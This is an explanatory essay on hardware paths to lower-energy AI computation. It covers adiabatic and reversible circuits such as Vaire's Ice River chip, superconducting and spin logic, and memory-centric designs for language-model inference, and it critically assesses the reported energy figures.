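Because of this relationship, total heat grows with the square of the number of steps when the running time and hardware are fixed. If a reversible program takes twice as many steps, each step must run twice as fast and releases twice as much heat, so the total rises fourfold. For the 58-fold overhead of the smallest checkpoint scheme, the total rises about 3,300-fold. Spreading the work over 58 times as many machines would limit the increase to 58-fold, but would add the cost of the extra machines.

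*Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (2005) calls memory the real limitation of Bennett's scheme, and AI chips are often short of memory already. Matrix multiplication is a favourable case because a machine can clear most of the leftover data within each layer by doing roughly twice the arithmetic.

Engineers still have to show that they can build a reversible computer at a worthwhile price, even if no law of physics forbids one. Frank, in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005), wrote that there is "no known positive lower bound" on the fraction of signal energy a machine must lose. He also wrote that the field still lacked fast, cheap switches that lose much less energy than transistors, a clock that recovers nearly all the energy it supplies to the circuit, and well-optimised reversible circuits and algorithms.

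## What have reversible circuits achieved so far?

Engineers have built small reversible chips that work, but they have measured only modest energy savings. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made test chips with adiabatic CMOS circuits, which use ordinary transistors but charge and discharge their nodes slowly. Many of the chips performed as expected, but none was developed into anything large enough to sell. The best-known recent chip, from the London company Vaire Computing, used about 30% less energy than a conventional equivalent. Vaire aims to build an AI chip nearly 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones.

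### Charging a node slowly

When an ordinary CMOS circuit charges a node of capacitance C, the full supply voltage V is initially across the transistor, and ½CV² turns into heat in its resistance R. Lowering R speeds up charging but doesn't reduce the loss.

An adiabatic circuit uses a supply whose voltage rises steadily from 0 to V over a time t. If t is much longer than RC, which is roughly the time the node needs to respond, the node's voltage stays close to the supply's and there is never much voltage across the transistor. The node takes in a charge of CV over the time t, so the current is CV/t. A current I produces heat in a resistance R at the rate I²R, so over the whole ramp

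heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

Suppose R is 10,000 ohms and C is a tenth of a femtofarad, which makes RC one picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds). A ramp of 100 picoseconds then loses 1% of CV², one-fiftieth of the loss from abrupt charging. Lowering the supply voltage just as slowly returns the charge, and the stored energy, to the supply with the same small loss.

Doubling the length of the ramp halves the heat. Hannah Earley showed in 2022 that reversible computers in general release more heat per step the faster they run. A circuit's power is the heat per step times the number of steps per second, so it rises with the square of the speed. A circuit running at half speed therefore uses a quarter of the power, and four of them do twice as much work as one full-speed circuit for the same power.

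Earley is also a co-founder of Vaire, which relies on this trade-off. Kahn (2025) reports in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show* that the company plans to make up for slow circuits by using many more of them, as GPUs already do. Earlier designers had mostly tried to match the speed of CPUs. The extra silicon may or may not be worth its price.

### Leakage sets a best speed

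Transistors also leak, so a very slow ramp wastes energy too. If the transistor's resistance when off is R_off, leakage turns about V²/R_off into heat every second. Adding this to the loss from charging gives

heat per ramp = CV² × (RC/t + t/(R_off C))

The first term shrinks as the ramp gets longer and the second grows. The total is lowest when they are equal, which happens when t is RC × √(R_off/R). *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) gives essentially the same rule: the best ramp time is roughly the geometric mean of the time a node takes to respond and the time it takes to lose its charge through leakage. At that point the heat is 2CV² × √(R/R_off). Dividing the ½CV² of an abrupt transition by this gives

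best saving = ¼ × √(R_off/R)

R_off/R is the transistor's on/off ratio, the current it carries when on divided by the current it leaks when off. The table shows the result for a ratio of one million.

| Length of ramp | Lost in charging, share of CV² | Lost through leakage, share of CV² | Saving over abrupt switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 RC | 10% | 0.001% | 5 times |
| 100 RC | 1% | 0.01% | 50 times |
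| 1,000 RC | 0.1% | 0.1% | 250 times |
| 10,000 RC | 0.01% | 1% | 50 times |
| 100,000 RC | 0.001% | 10% | 5 times |

The possible saving grows with the square root of the transistor's on/off ratio, so a ratio a hundred times higher allows only ten times the saving. Engineers can raise the ratio with thicker insulation under the gate, purer materials, lower temperatures or a higher threshold voltage (the voltage at which the transistor turns on). But a higher threshold conflicts with lowering the supply voltage, which also saves energy. Even an ideal transistor at room temperature needs about 0.06 volts for each factor of ten in its on/off ratio, so a ratio of one million takes at least 0.36 volts. An adiabatic circuit therefore can't also run at the 0.1 or 0.2 volts in the most optimistic estimates for conventional chips.

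Real circuits perform worse than the formula predicts. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, adds a third loss that stays the same however slow the ramp is. It arises partly because some transistors stop conducting before the node reaches the supply voltage. Thornton also warns that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit means little without the circuit's speed, since slowing the circuit down can improve the figure.

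### A supply that takes its energy back

Recovering charge is useful only if the supply can store the energy and reuse it. Adiabatic chips do this with a resonator, usually a circuit in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor (a coil of wire that stores energy in its magnetic field) and a capacitance, which can include the nodes of the logic. Energy flows from the inductor into the nodes and back in each cycle, and an outside source replaces what the circuit loses. The resonator's oscillating voltage serves as both power supply and clock.

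A resonator with quality factor Q loses roughly 2π/Q of its stored energy in each cycle, so one with a Q of 100 loses about 6%. If all the stored energy passes through the logic once per cycle, that limits the saving to about 16-fold, even if the logic itself loses no energy. A 250-fold saving would need a Q of about 1,600. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) calls efficient resonant recovery at room temperature "quite challenging to achieve".

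DeBenedictis thinks the inductor is the main reason earlier chips never scaled up, and notes that researchers had identified the problem by 1993. A reversible chip may draw little power from outside, but the power flowing between its resonator and its logic is about as much as an ordinary chip draws. To replace a 100-watt chip running at one gigahertz, the resonator would have to deliver and take back about 100 billionths of a joule every cycle. Small metal inductors store little energy, and their resistance turns part of it into heat.

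The resonator must also produce a trapezoidal wave, which rises in a straight line, stays flat, falls and stays flat again. Adiabatic logic works best with this shape because, during the flat parts, the next stage of logic can use a steady value and transistors can switch on without a voltage across them. A simple resonator produces a wave that swings smoothly up and down, and Kahn describes designing one that produces a trapezoidal wave as one of Vaire's main engineering problems.

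### The price of one irreversible step

To recover a node's charge gradually, the supply has to start its downward ramp at the node's current voltage, which is V if the node holds a 1 and zero if it holds a 0. A reversible circuit still has the information from which it calculated the bit, such as the two inputs of an AND gate, and can use it to switch on the right transistors. A circuit that has discarded this information can't select the right path. It has to connect the node to ground whatever the bit's value, and if the node was charged, its energy turns into heat at once.

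Thornton therefore says that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit dissipates a full CV² instead of the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. The node stores only half of CV², but either amount is thousands of times the limit. For the average wire in an H100, which is 240 nanometres long, CV² is nearly 6,000 kT. Thornton puts the energy of CMOS switching about six orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, which seems too high for wires that short.

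No law of physics requires such a large loss. Jun and colleagues erased a bit for about 0.71 kT by slowly lowering the barrier between its two states, but ordinary logic gates have no barrier that the supply can lower in this way. Engineers who want to save energy with CMOS therefore have a reason to avoid erasures even when their circuits dissipate far more than the Landauer limit. If one in every hundred node resets is irreversible, the circuit can't cut its energy loss by more than about 100-fold, however slowly it runs.

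Reversible circuits can occasionally erase bits without using much energy. If a neural network layer with 1,024 inputs erases only its outputs, it erases one bit for every 128 multiplications, and full discharges on short wires add about 45 kT per multiplication. An 8-bit multiplication and its addition would take about 400,000 kT on a conventional chip, even at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated.

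Reversible logic adds overhead, including extra wires and steps to clear intermediate results. The software tool RENESIS compares this overhead with the energy recovered. It converts an ordinary circuit design into an adiabatic one and keeps a change only if it lowers the estimated energy use or the estimated information erased without raising the other. On 19 test circuits not used to develop the tool, optional extra passes improved 15, and the median energy was 91% of the tool's default result. These figures come from a model that excludes losses in the resonator.

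### Vaire's Ice River chip

Vaire made its first test chip, Ice River, in a 22-nanometre process with flat transistors, an older technology than the FinFETs in an H100. The chip contains a resonator and some simple reversible circuits, including an adder. In Vaire's August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who works on the design, told the magazine that no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with a resonant power supply on the chip itself.

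More detailed figures use Vaire's recovery factor, which its white paper *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines as the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy that turns into heat. A conventional circuit has a factor of 1. With a factor of 2, half of the energy returns to the resonator, and in general the share saved is 1 − 1/factor.

| Result | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
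|---|---|---|
| Simulation before the tests | 2 | 50% |
| Capacitor array, measured | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder, measured | 1.41 | 29% |

The white paper contains no measurements from Ice River. The factors of 1.77 and 1.41 appear in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which cites a report in the trade publication EE Times and attributes the figures to Earley. The Quantum Zeitgeist article is careless. It says the chip reclaims 1.77 times the energy that a conventional circuit would dissipate, which would be impossible, and one heading turns 1.77 into "177 Fold". It also dates the announcement to 9 March 2025, although Kahn wrote in May that the chips were still on their way from the factory. Vaire did present results from the chip at a trade conference that September, according to AI Infra Summit's *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025).

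Despite these errors, the figure for the adder is probably right, because it works out to almost exactly the 30% reported in Science News. But both numbers seem to come from Vaire. The outside engineers the magazine quoted welcomed the result but hadn't measured it, and no independent laboratory appears to have published a test of the chip.

The choice of baseline matters as much as who did the measuring. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Vaire compared the heat from its resonator with that from a standard driver, which switches the voltage abruptly. This is a good test of the resonator and shows that the chip recovers energy, but it doesn't show that a reversible adder uses less energy than the best ordinary adder engineers could make with the same process. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the first chip's logic was simple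 and unoptimised, and that the second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area.

It would be harder for an adiabatic adder to use less energy than the best ordinary adder. Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which by Thornton's estimate roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also charge their nodes in every clock cycle, whether or not a value has changed. In a conventional chip, only about 10% of transistors typically switch in a given cycle. An adiabatic version with the same capacitance could therefore need a recovery factor of about 10 to match the conventional chip's energy use. Busy arithmetic circuits switch more often, so their adiabatic versions would need a lower factor, though probably still above 1.41.

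Ice River handles data at 500 megahertz, while an H100 has a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz. Vaire wants to reach one gigahertz with its next chip, but in November 2026 its website mentioned no chip newer than Ice River. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) calls Vaire's component promising but says that more demonstrators must follow.

Larger energy savings have been reported for another research chip on a tiny AI task. The chip sorts 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white images into four classes, using 16 units that multiply and add by moving charge between capacitors. Its designers made it in a 130-nanometre process, and it classified more than 95% of images correctly. They measured energy savings of 2.1 to 6.8 times over an equivalent CMOS circuit that also computes with capacitors. The chip is partly analog, and the comparison doesn't include a modern digital accelerator.

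### Where 4,000 times comes from

eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing* gives an AI processor approaching 4,000 times the energy efficiency of conventional ones as the company's goal. The website FirstPrinciples attributes the same figure to theoretical estimates of what reversible chips could achieve, and reports that Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Nobody has measured anything close to a 4,000-fold saving on a reversible chip.

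According to the leakage formula, a 4,000-fold saving would need transistors with an on/off ratio of about 260 million and ramps 16,000 times as long as RC. If RC is one picosecond, each ramp lasts 16 nanoseconds. A cycle of two ramps and two equally long flat parts would take 64 nanoseconds, so the circuit would run at about 16 megahertz, or a thirtieth of Ice River's speed. The resonator would need a Q of about 25,000. These figures are idealised, since the formula leaves out irreversible steps and every other source of loss.

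### The case against: low-power CMOS

The physicist Thomas Theis, formerly of IBM, has objected that studies in the 1990s found no advantage for such circuits over ordinary low-power CMOS. That is the right comparison, because a designer who can accept a slower clock has other ways to save energy, such as lowering the supply voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the CV² loss to a quarter, without a resonator or reversible logic. A conventional circuit could match the 29% saving of Vaire's adder by lowering its voltage by only 16%.

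Frank has argued that energy lost in the combined clock and power supply ruled out commercial use of the earlier adiabatic designs. If he is right, the logic was sound, and those designs failed because of a component that engineers can still improve. The history of the test chips gives his argument some support. According to DeBenedictis, nearly all the test chips used conventional inductors outside the chip. Kahn adds that in the MIT prototypes of the late 1990s, extra components and longer circuit paths used up some of the savings.

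Frank's explanation accounts for the old results, but it isn't evidence that a better supply would change the outcome. Ice River has its resonator on the chip and still saves less than a moderate cut in voltage would. Before the chip arrived, Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described a suitable test to Kahn. It would compare a chip with reversible circuits and a reversible clock to a conventional chip that does the same computation in a standard circuit style. To address Theis's objection, the conventional chip should also run at the voltage that suits its speed.

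DeBenedictis warns of a possible "infinite loop" in which funders keep paying for similar test chips that reach the same milestone. Each time, critics list the same drawbacks, such as leakage, extra area and immature design tools, and the next project's backers accept them as risks. He thinks the next chip is worth funding only if it solves a problem that earlier ones didn't.

### Superconducting inductors

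DeBenedictis proposes replacing the metal inductor with a kinetic inductor, which is made of a superconducting film. An ordinary inductor stores energy in a magnetic field that spreads and disturbs nearby components. A kinetic inductor stores energy mainly in the motion of its charge carriers, so designers can pack these inductors closely together. The superconductor also wastes little energy because it has almost no resistance. The film has to be very cold, about 4 K for the niobium process in his example.

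A square of film with inductance L that can carry a current I stores at most ½LI². With the figures for that process, one square centimetre can supply about 2.7 watts at one gigahertz. This is enough for Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum processors and already works at such temperatures. It measures 4 by 4 millimetres and uses 10 to 165 milliwatts, while a single layer of inductors over the same area could supply 425 milliwatts. An AI accelerator such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

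These results come from equations and circuit models, and nobody has built the chip. DeBenedictis presents them as a way to judge where reversible logic is feasible, and doesn't claim it is ready for general use. Controllers for quantum computers are a sensible first target because removing each joule of heat at 4 K takes far more than a joule of refrigeration energy.

### Superconducting logic and its refrigerator

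Engineers can also make the logic itself from superconductors. A common building block is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. A device called a quantum flux parametron combines two junctions with small superconducting loops and stores a bit as the direction of the magnetic flux in its main loop. It behaves like a particle in one of two wells, and control currents can raise or lower the energy barrier between the wells. In the adiabatic version, these currents change slowly enough for the device to follow them with little energy loss.

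Researchers measured a loss of 24 kT per junction in an adder made of such devices. At 4 K, kT is 75 times smaller than at room temperature, so the loss is about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than the Landauer limit at room temperature. But this excludes the energy used for cooling. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, puts the efficiency of cooling at 4 K at about 3 × 10⁻³, so removing one joule of heat takes about 330 joules of electricity, compared with 74 for a perfect refrigerator.

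Including the energy for cooling, each junction therefore uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 110 kT at room temperature. That is about 50 times less than an H100 loses on the average wire it charges. But it is slightly more than the loss from a transistor and its wire at the limit of conventional chips, which would be about 85 kT in the middle of Ho and colleagues' range. These comparisons are rough because a junction isn't equivalent to a transistor. Superconducting circuits are also large. In the process that DeBenedictis uses, wires are at least 0.8 micrometres wide, about 17 times the distance between neighbouring transistor gates on an H100.

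The same correction for cooling applies to a newer result, a superconducting memory bit that uses a tiny whirlpool of current (Amir, 2026, *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*). Its energy per flip, estimated from simulations and excluding cooling, is about five times the Landauer limit at the bit's own temperature of −269 °C. The reported advantage over today's chips is a million-fold. Dividing by 330 to account for cooling reduces that to about 3,000-fold, before counting the control circuits.

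### Computing with momentum

Most designs for low-energy logic wait for a device to settle into an energy well before the next step. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) proposes using the device's motion too. The paper simulates two coupled quantum flux parametrons, which together act like a particle in a landscape with four wells, one for each two-bit state.

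If the second bit is 0, their operation sets the first bit to 1, which erases its previous value. If the second bit is 1, the operation flips the first bit, which is reversible. The flip moves a particle in the left well to the right well and vice versa, so the two possible paths cross. At the crossing point, where the particle started can be determined from its direction of travel but not from its position alone. A design that relied only on position would lose the information there.

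The operation contains a NAND gate (an AND gate followed by a NOT), from which engineers can build any digital circuit. The operation erases half a bit on average, so it must release at least 0.35 kT of heat. In the simulations, a slower method that uses only position used an average of 54 kT. The momentum method was faster and made fewer errors without using more energy. Tang and colleagues describe their design as ready for an experiment. So far, other researchers have demonstrated momentum computing with a single bit, using a tiny vibrating beam.

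### Computing with quantum coherence

The proposal by Loss stores each bit in the spin of a hole, a missing electron that behaves like a positive charge, in a germanium chip. Small voltage pulses make the hole hop between two sites where its spin rotates around different axes. The pulses flip the spin only if its two neighbours are both in a particular state, which makes the device a Toffoli gate. The rotation follows quantum mechanics, but the bits start and end as ordinary 0s and 1s, so this is not a quantum algorithm.

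Experimenters have already moved and rotated spins in this way. The complete gate has only been simulated, and in simulation it takes 172 nanoseconds and is wrong up to 0.53% of the time. The table gives the energies of the cold devices as electricity drawn at the wall, assuming the same cooling efficiency for all of them and leaving out the control electronics.

| Device | Evidence | Loss at 4 K | Electricity with cooling, in room-temperature kT |
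|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting adder, per junction | Measured | 24 kT | 110 |
| Superconducting memory bit, per flip | Simulated | 3.5 kT | 15 |
| Parametron operation without momentum, if run at 4 K | Simulated | 54 kT | 240 |
| Spin gate, with losses assumed for an existing device | Simulated | 87 kT | 390 |
| Spin gate, with improved devices | Projected | 0.07–0.5 kT | 0.3–2 |

Loss's paper estimates that a Toffoli gate made from conventional transistors would use about 39,000 kT even if each transistor switched at the lowest practical energy. The spin gate would use about 100 times less energy with the losses assumed for an existing device, and about 30,000 times less with those assumed for improved devices. But the spin gate's error rate, one in every few hundred operations, is far too high for digital logic. The paper considers correcting errors by majority vote, with an overhead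 factor of 81. If energy use rises by the same factor, the 100-fold advantage nearly disappears, so the proposal depends on the improved devices. One source of pulses would also have to drive at least five million gates to keep the control electronics from dominating the energy use.

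## What is gained by computing where the data are stored?

Reversible circuits would lower the energy of switching. But when a language model answers a single user, moving its weights from memory to the arithmetic units takes far more energy and time than the arithmetic does. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck and try to relieve it by bringing memory and arithmetic closer together. How much energy this saves depends heavily on how many users share each read of the weights from memory.

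### The energy of one token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an ordinary model uses all its weights for each one. With 70 billion weights of 8 bits, the chip reads 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits per token. At 5 picojoules (pJ, 10⁻¹² joules) per bit, that takes 2.8 joules. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so that makes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 150 femtojoules per operation, slightly more than an FP8 operation takes in a data centre of Rubin GPUs at peak speed, the arithmetic takes about 0.02 joules. Reading the weights therefore takes about 130 times as much energy as calculating with them.

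The 5 pJ is a round figure for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside the processor in most accelerators. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives roughly 40 watts for a stack that delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, or about 3 pJ per bit. Some papers use a much higher figure. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for 64 bits, or 20 to 41 pJ per bit, but that figure dates from 45-nanometre chips and doesn't describe HBM.

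Servers save most of this energy by answering requests in batches, which spreads the reading energy over all the requests in a batch. The arithmetic per token stays the same.

| Requests served together | Reading weights, joules per token | Arithmetic, joules per token | Most that a better memory could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 130 times |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 14 times |
| 130 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 times |
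| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 1.1 times |

With a batch of 130 requests, even a memory that used no energy would only halve the total energy use. A busy data centre can often fill a batch of that size, so on these figures new memory designs would save a much smaller share of the energy there than in a phone or a robot with one user.

### The stored context

The example leaves out the key-value cache, which holds numbers for every earlier token in the conversation that the model needs to write the next one. Each request has its own cache, so a batch can't share it. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 16-bit numbers, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000.

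At 5 pJ per bit, reading the shorter cache takes 0.05 joules for each new token, and reading the longer one takes 1.7 joules. The shorter read takes more than twice as much energy as the arithmetic, and the longer one about 80 times as much, at any batch size. Long contexts also make it harder to fit large batches in memory. The caches of 130 requests with 128,000 tokens each would fill about 5,600 gigabytes, the memory of 19 Rubin GPUs. Better memory could therefore still save a lot of energy in data centres if many users work with long documents or with models that reason at length.

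Software competes for the same saving. The developer DeepSeek uses a method called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache to roughly a tenth of its size in the original Transformer design. (The Llama figures already include a simpler saving of this kind.)

The example also simplifies the model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral, for instance, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights. Fewer weights have to be read for each token, but requests that need different experts share fewer of them. Processing a prompt takes much less energy per token than writing an answer because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens at once, so they share the weights as requests in a batch do. The example also ignores cooling, idle chips and the links between chips.

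### Stacking memory and logic

The smallest change from current practice is to keep digital logic and ordinary memory but shorten the path between them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) already does this, but its bandwidth hasn't kept up with the speed of arithmetic. According to Ma and Patterson of Google, the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. A gigabyte of HBM also became 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025.

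One proposal is to put arithmetic units in the bottom chip of the memory stack, or to stack memory and processor with a wider connection between them. The first version is expected to match HBM's bandwidth at a third to a half of the power. Reading the weights in the example would then take 0.9 to 1.4 joules per token. Heat is the main difficulty, because a stack has less surface to cool. Running the arithmetic units at a low clock speed and voltage would reduce the heat, and should slow the system little because the units mostly wait for data. These are estimates for a research direction, and a working system may save less.

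Stacks of flash memory are another proposal. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as a stack of HBM, but it could draw up to twice the power at the same bandwidth. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold the weights but not the key-value cache. Flash would reduce the number of chips a large model needs rather than the energy per bit.

### Keeping the whole model on the chip

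The fast memory on the processor chip is SRAM. The companies Cerebras and Groq designed chips with enough of it to run a model without off-chip memory.

Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer. The processor has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and can read all of it in about 2 microseconds, whereas an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of HBM. A Groq chip has only 230 megabytes of SRAM, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 576 chips, in nine racks, according to Patel and Singh. They report about 300 tokens a second for each user, ten times the speed of an H100, at 1 to 3 joules per token. Reading the same weights from HBM for a single user takes a similar amount of energy, 2.8 joules, so the figures show a large gain in speed but no clear gain in energy. The figures are also second-hand and given without a batch size.

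Ma and Patterson say SRAM alone is not enough, because language models soon outgrew it and both Cerebras and Groq had to add external memory. Customers still pay for the speed. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would use 750 megawatts of Cerebras hardware through 2028, in a deal worth more than $10 billion. A month earlier, NVIDIA had licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion.

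IBM's research chip NorthPole divides its memory among 256 small cores, each with its own arithmetic units. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 of these chips in six servers. They shortened the weights to 4 bits and retrained the model on eight H100s for up to two weeks. It then averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original.

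The system served 28 users with contexts of up to 2,048 tokens and generated 10,341 tokens a second. Its six servers drew 10.0 kilowatts in total, or about 1 joule per token if speed and power were measured under the same conditions. This figure covers whole servers, unlike many results in this field, and so includes the 3.7 kilowatts that the six servers draw even when idle.

DeBole and colleagues give no GPU baseline, but a rough one is easy to calculate. The weights take up 4 gigabytes and the caches of 28 users roughly another 4. At its peak bandwidth, one H100 could read both in about 2.4 milliseconds, slightly less than the 2.8 milliseconds NorthPole takes between a user's tokens. Real GPUs fall short of their peak bandwidth, but even at a fifth of it, five H100s could match NorthPole's output with 3.5 kilowatts, not counting their servers. Their result therefore doesn't show that NorthPole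 uses less energy than a modern GPU. IBM made the chip with an older 12-nanometre process, so the same design might do much better with a newer one.

NorthPole's main limitation here is memory capacity. The chips also have to store the key-value caches, which leaves room for only 28 users. Their requests pass through a chain of about 80 stages, so roughly two-thirds of the chips are idle at any moment. When the context doubles to 4,096 tokens, only 14 users fit and output halves.

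A smaller model suits the chip far better. In an earlier test, 16 cards ran a 3-billion-parameter model at 28,356 tokens a second and drew 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token. That figure counts only the cards. If the whole server drew 1.7 kilowatts, as each server did in the larger test, the figure would be about 0.06 joules per token.

### Digital arithmetic inside memory chips

Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM have built memory chips that contain small processors next to the memory cells. Ma and Patterson estimate that such chips achieve 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory. If the energy falls by the same factor, the example model would need 0.3 to 0.6 joules to read its weights for a single user. With a batch of 13 to 27 requests, reading the weights would then take only as much energy as the arithmetic.

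Even so, they recommend separate chips for memory and logic in data centres. Each processor inside a memory chip can reach only its own bank of 32 to 64 megabytes, so programmers would have to cut 70 gigabytes of weights into between 1,100 and 2,200 pieces that rarely exchange data. Logic made in memory factories is also slower and less efficient, and every processor takes up space that could hold data. Phones seem more promising to them, because a phone runs smaller models for one user.

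Patel and Singh are more optimistic and call processing in memory "the most promising near-term response to the memory wall". They expect GPUs to process the prompts and the memory chips to generate the answers. The two positions differ mainly over software. Ma and Patterson say that in their experience such chips are too hard to program for large language models, and that practical experience deserves more weight than a good bandwidth figure. But sharing the work with GPUs would leave the memory chips with less to do. Measurements of a complete server running a large model with a realistic mix of contexts would be better evidence than either argument.

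Other researchers want the memory cells themselves to do the logic. Perkowitz reports in *The physics of novel computation* that Shahar Kvatinsky's group showed in 2026 that small magnetic memories can perform logical operations on the bits they hold. Magnetic cells also keep their data without power. Noise is still a problem, large arrays are still hard to make, and running a neural network would take far more than logical operations in a small array.

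### Multiplying with resistors

An analog array stores each weight as the conductance (the inverse of resistance) of a memory cell. The cells sit at the crossings of a grid of wires. To multiply the weights by a list of inputs, the chip applies each input as a voltage to one row of the grid.

By Ohm's law, a cell with conductance G at voltage V passes a current of G × V into its column wire, so the cell has done a multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. The current at the end of column j is therefore

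I_j = G₁_j V₁ + G₂_j V₂ + G₃_j V₃ + …

This is one entry of the matrix-vector product, and all the columns produce their entries at the same time.

For the earlier layer with weights 3 and 2 and inputs 4 and 5, the cells could have conductances of 3 and 2 microsiemens (millionths of an ampere per volt), and the rows could carry 0.04 and 0.05 volts. The cells then pass 0.12 and 0.10 microamperes, and the column carries their sum, 0.22, which stands for 22. The weights stay in the array throughout. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent a weight as the difference between two cells' conductances.

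The answer is only approximate. Thermal motion adds noise to every current, and each additional bit of precision takes about four times as much energy, for the same statistical reason as in Cannell's estimate for synapses. Setting a cell's conductance also leaves a small error, and in many materials the conductance then drifts. If the conductance fell with the 0.05th power of time, it would halve between one second and 12 days after programming. Scaling up the answer can correct for drift that all the cells share, but not for random differences between them.

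The rest of the computer is digital, so every input must be converted to a voltage and every column current must be converted back to bits. Suppose reading out one column takes 2 picojoules. In an array with 1,024 rows, this energy is spread over 1,024 multiplications and adds 2 femtojoules to each. With 64 rows, it adds 31 femtojoules. Larger arrays therefore use less conversion energy per multiplication, but their longer wires lose more voltage and take longer to settle. Their sums are also harder to read exactly, because a sum of 1,024 products of 8-bit numbers can take up 26 bits and an 8-bit converter keeps only eight of them.

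Analog arrays suit weights, which stay fixed while a model runs. They suit the key-value cache less well, because it grows with every token and the chip would have to keep programming new cells. An array could remove most of the energy used to read weights without reducing the energy used to read the cache, which grows with the length of the context.

*Maximum-Entropy Analog Computing Approaching ExaOPS-per-Watt Energy-efficiency at the RF-Edge* (Undavalli, Rashed and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that shows how strongly energy depends on precision. The chip, built in a 22-nanometre process, compares radio signals, which requires the same sums of products as a neural network. It relies on the combined response of many transistors rather than on Ohm's law in single cells. When the circuit for 256 pairs of samples runs for 20 nanoseconds, it is accurate to 8 bits and performs 1,793 trillion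 operations per joule for the whole system, or 2,940 trillion for the computing core alone. After only 10 picoseconds it is accurate to slightly more than 3 bits, but about 450 times as efficient. If each extra bit took four times the energy, giving up five bits would raise efficiency about 1,000-fold, so the measured dependence on precision is a little weaker than that rule predicts.

These figures aren't comparable with those for GPUs, because Undavalli and colleagues describe them as bit operations, and one 8-bit multiplication takes several of those. Radio signals are also already analog, so processing them suits analog hardware unusually well. The chip doesn't run a neural network, so it can't show whether a language model would stay accurate through dozens of layers on an analog machine.

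### Chips that send spikes

Nerve cells send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, only when something happens. In the 1980s the engineer Carver Mead proposed building electronics on similar principles and called them neuromorphic. Mead had analog circuits in mind, but Intel's Loihi 2, the best-documented neuromorphic chip of recent years, is digital. Each of its 120 cores has its own memory and sends a message only when a value isn't zero, so inactive neurons use little energy. Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can simulate up to a billion neurons with 128 billion connections.

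In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put a language model with 370 million parameters on 24 Loihi 2 chips. They chose one whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, up to a common scale, so that addition and subtraction replace multiplication. The model also uses a fixed-size memory instead of a key-value cache, so the energy per token doesn't grow with the length of the context. The table shows their results for one request at a time, at the most favourable context length for each machine.

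| Hardware | Model | Writing, millijoules per token | Reading a prompt, millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | Multiplication-free, 370 million | 405 | 3.7 |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | Qwen2, 500 million | 785 | 4.4 |
| H100 | Multiplication-free, 370 million | 9,800 | 0.9 |
| H100 | Transformer, 370 million | 5,500 | 3.8 |

Loihi 2 generated text with about half the energy used by the Jetson, a small GPU for robots and other devices. But the Jetson ran Qwen2, which was much more accurate than the model on Loihi 2, averaging 51.1 on six language tests against 39.6. A Transformer similar to the Loihi model in size and training scored 41.1, so better training probably explains most of Qwen2's lead.

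Loihi 2's much larger advantage over the H100 is misleading. At peak bandwidth, an H100 could read the model's 0.74 gigabytes of weights 4,500 times a second, but in these tests it generated only 13 to 23 tokens a second. Software overhead, rather than memory, probably limited its speed. When the H100 could process a 16,000-token prompt in parallel, it used a quarter of the energy that Loihi 2 used for the same model.

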